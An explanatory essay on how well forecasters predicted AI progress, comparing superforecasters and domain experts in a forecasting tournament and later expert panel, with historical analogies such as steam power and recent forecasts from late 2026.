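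The two sides learned to summarise each other's arguments well but hardly changed their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Some of those who became less worried credited new interest from governments rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

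Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to make predictions. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and that inventing a technology, deploying it and adapting to it all take longer than people expect. The worried participants thought AI would change the world so much that base rates would be of little help. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary.

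In an argument about human extinction, a worried participant whom the researchers call Wesley compared the situation to a car with a stuck accelerator. The driver is still steering well, and a forecaster who relies on the record expects no crash because there hasn't been one yet. Blake, a sceptic, accepted that the car might crash, but thought that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash within a particular tenth of a mile. Forecasters of AI progress also have to decide when a past record stops being a good guide.

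Rosenberg and colleagues report that participants' historical comparisons included the Industrial Revolution, the extinction of other species after humans arrived, false alarms about technology such as the Y2K bug, and the economic growth that followed earlier inventions. None of these is a technology that improved quickly and then stopped improving, so the standard examples of plateaus don't seem to have been central to the sceptics' case.

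The closest comparison was with self-driving cars, which had handled ordinary driving long before they could handle every situation. Sceptics argued that AI might similarly learn to do more than 95% of human mental work and still leave a "long tail" of important tasks that need people. Its usefulness would then plateau more than its ability, and the plateau could last for years if the remaining tasks mattered most.

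Another sceptic, Kim, listed books and trucks alongside computer chips as technologies that had helped to improve themselves without causing runaway growth. Books spread the knowledge that people used to print more books, and trucks carried parts for more trucks. Xander, on the worried side, replied that a shortage of people to invent things had always limited growth, and that a company could build data centres full of digital workers in much less than the 20 years or so it takes to raise a human generation. Dean, a sceptic, answered that data centres take years to build and that chip makers probably couldn't even produce five times as many AI chips.

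Later chip sales partly support both Xander and Dean. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, a rate at which it takes about 21 months to grow fivefold. That is very fast for an industry, but too slow for an explosion that ends within months.

One sceptical participant did predict "a general stagnation in the technology" as AI companies published less of their work and governments moved towards regulation. Companies became more secretive, but AI has not stagnated since.

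### What the sceptics' late dates meant

The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried participants, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Even so, most of the sceptics didn't expect AI to level off below human ability.

Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, which left only about a one in ten chance that it would plateau below that level for the rest of the century. Their forecasts still allowed for shorter plateaus.

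The sceptics gave late dates partly because they thought that robots would improve more slowly than software and that AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but that people wouldn't use it widely, because it cost too much or because societies decided against it. The worried participants gave this 4%. This outcome is more like the end of the Apollo programme, when people stopped using an ability they had, than like the limit on chemical explosives.

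However, the sceptics' median estimate was only a 5% chance that yearly corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter or less of its 2021 level by 2030.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, written by the tournament's organisers, compares them with the forecasts. Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests, namely MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

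The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, while the experts' was 2030.

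On each question, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a fairer measure of the experts' advantage than the combined ratio of about 65, which treats the four results as independent. The same advances in language models raised all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should still happen about one time in ten, so the scores alone can't rule out bad luck.

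Even so, all four errors were in the same direction. The most natural explanation is that superforecasters gave too much weight to the possibility of slow change over a period of less than three years. The habit of expecting little to happen often works well for elections and wars, but it probably made their forecasts less accurate in a field where test scores were rising every few months.

The Olympiad result also casts doubt on a common argument for slow progress, which is that AI would need a breakthrough beyond scaling. Some teams made this argument, and they may have been partly right, because the systems that reached gold standard in 2025 were reasoning models, which companies began to release only in September 2024. But the new method arrived within two years of the tournament. The need for a breakthrough supports a late forecast only if there is also reason to think the breakthrough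 will take a long time.

### What the scores can't settle

Forecasters made the opposite error in green technology, where they overestimated progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so the AI scores don't show that experts are generally better at predicting progress.

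Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The questions ranged from nuclear weapons to carbon capture, so the result is only weak evidence about AI in particular. It fits Farmer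 and Lafond's finding that it is hard to forecast a technology's cost more accurately than by continuing its trend.

The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The sceptics' date of 2450 could be right even though superforecasters underestimated AI in 2025, because a forecast for the next three years depends mostly on current trends, while one for the next century depends on obstacles that nobody has met yet. The next group of questions, which includes whether Bostrom says that AGI exists, will have answers in 2030.

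### The expert panel of 2025

The gap between superforecasters and experts was much smaller in a later survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of this regular survey, which began in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters, surveyed separately, expected only slightly less progress than the experts. The different kinds of expert also gave similar answers, though individuals within each group disagreed a great deal.

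Panel members divided 100% among three scenarios for 2030, one of which resembled a plateau. On average, experts gave 28% to this slow scenario, in which AI stayed close to its 2025 abilities, 23% to a rapid one, and 49% to something in between. The rapid scenario was the closest to the predictions of AI company leaders, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

Taken literally, 28% is a very high estimate. Progress would have had to stall almost at once for AI in 2030 to be close to its 2025 level. The eleven performance records that AI Impacts collected imply about a 4% chance that a stall begins within a given year. Lindy's law, counting from 2019, would have put that chance at about 14% in mid-2025. But panel members chose the nearest of three descriptions, so some who chose the slow scenario may have expected modest progress without a real stall.

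Events since then have counted against the slow scenario. The longest time horizon METR has measured rose from a little over two hours in August 2025 to about a working week in November 2026. Unless that metric is badly misleading, AI in 2030 will be much more capable than it was in 2025, even if progress stops today.

The experts were also too cautious about mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. In November 2026 another, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI. If the median expert's 60% is spread evenly over the years to 2040, it implies only about an 8% chance of success by November 2026.

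This single success in mathematics is not much evidence about forecasts of AI adoption, which depends on what people and companies choose to do. Murphy and colleagues also asked about adoption, and the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

### Steam power and the limits of a method

Some people still argue that a successful method will eventually run out. Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, compares today's AI with steam. Engineers first used steam engines on a large scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. Over fifty years later, a separate condenser made the engines efficient enough to drive factories. By about 1838, steamships could carry enough coal to cross an ocean and still have room for a profitable cargo. The steam turbine followed in 1884 and made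 it possible to generate electricity for wide areas.

Brooks argues that around 1900 steam stopped being the best answer to new problems. It lost to petrol in cars and was unsuitable for aircraft and rockets, although most power stations still use it. Brooks sums this up as "Things work until they don't." Neural networks and reinforcement learning have had one success after another, but they too may reach problems they can't solve. Brooks says nobody knows when this will happen or how far the methods will go first.

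The history of steam is a good reason not to assume that neural networks will solve everything, but a weak reason to expect AI to stall soon, because people kept finding important new uses for steam for almost two centuries. Engines in general also kept improving after 1900. Petrol and electric motors already existed when steam lost its lead, so there was no long gap between one method and the next.

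Brooks's other maxim, "Things don't work until they do", is more worrying for anyone who expects uninterrupted progress. Brooks argues that new technologies need decades of sustained work before they become practical. A successor to neural networks could therefore arrive too late to prevent a plateau. The risk is lower if alternatives are already well advanced, or if AI can shorten the work. Because of this risk, Brooks recommends working on successors now, while current methods are still succeeding.

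### Two forecasts from November 2026

Other observers have recently come to expect faster progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

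Patel's new dates are not separate evidence from the mathematical results, so counting both would count the same evidence twice. The dates also depend on whether progress in mathematics carries over to work that is harder to check. AI research is partly like mathematics, because a computer can measure whether a new training method works, but it can take months to find out whether researchers chose the right experiments.

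The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which doesn't imply a long plateau. It is also 20 years earlier than the median superforecaster in 2022 expected AI to pass the tournament's four tests, a much easier milestone.
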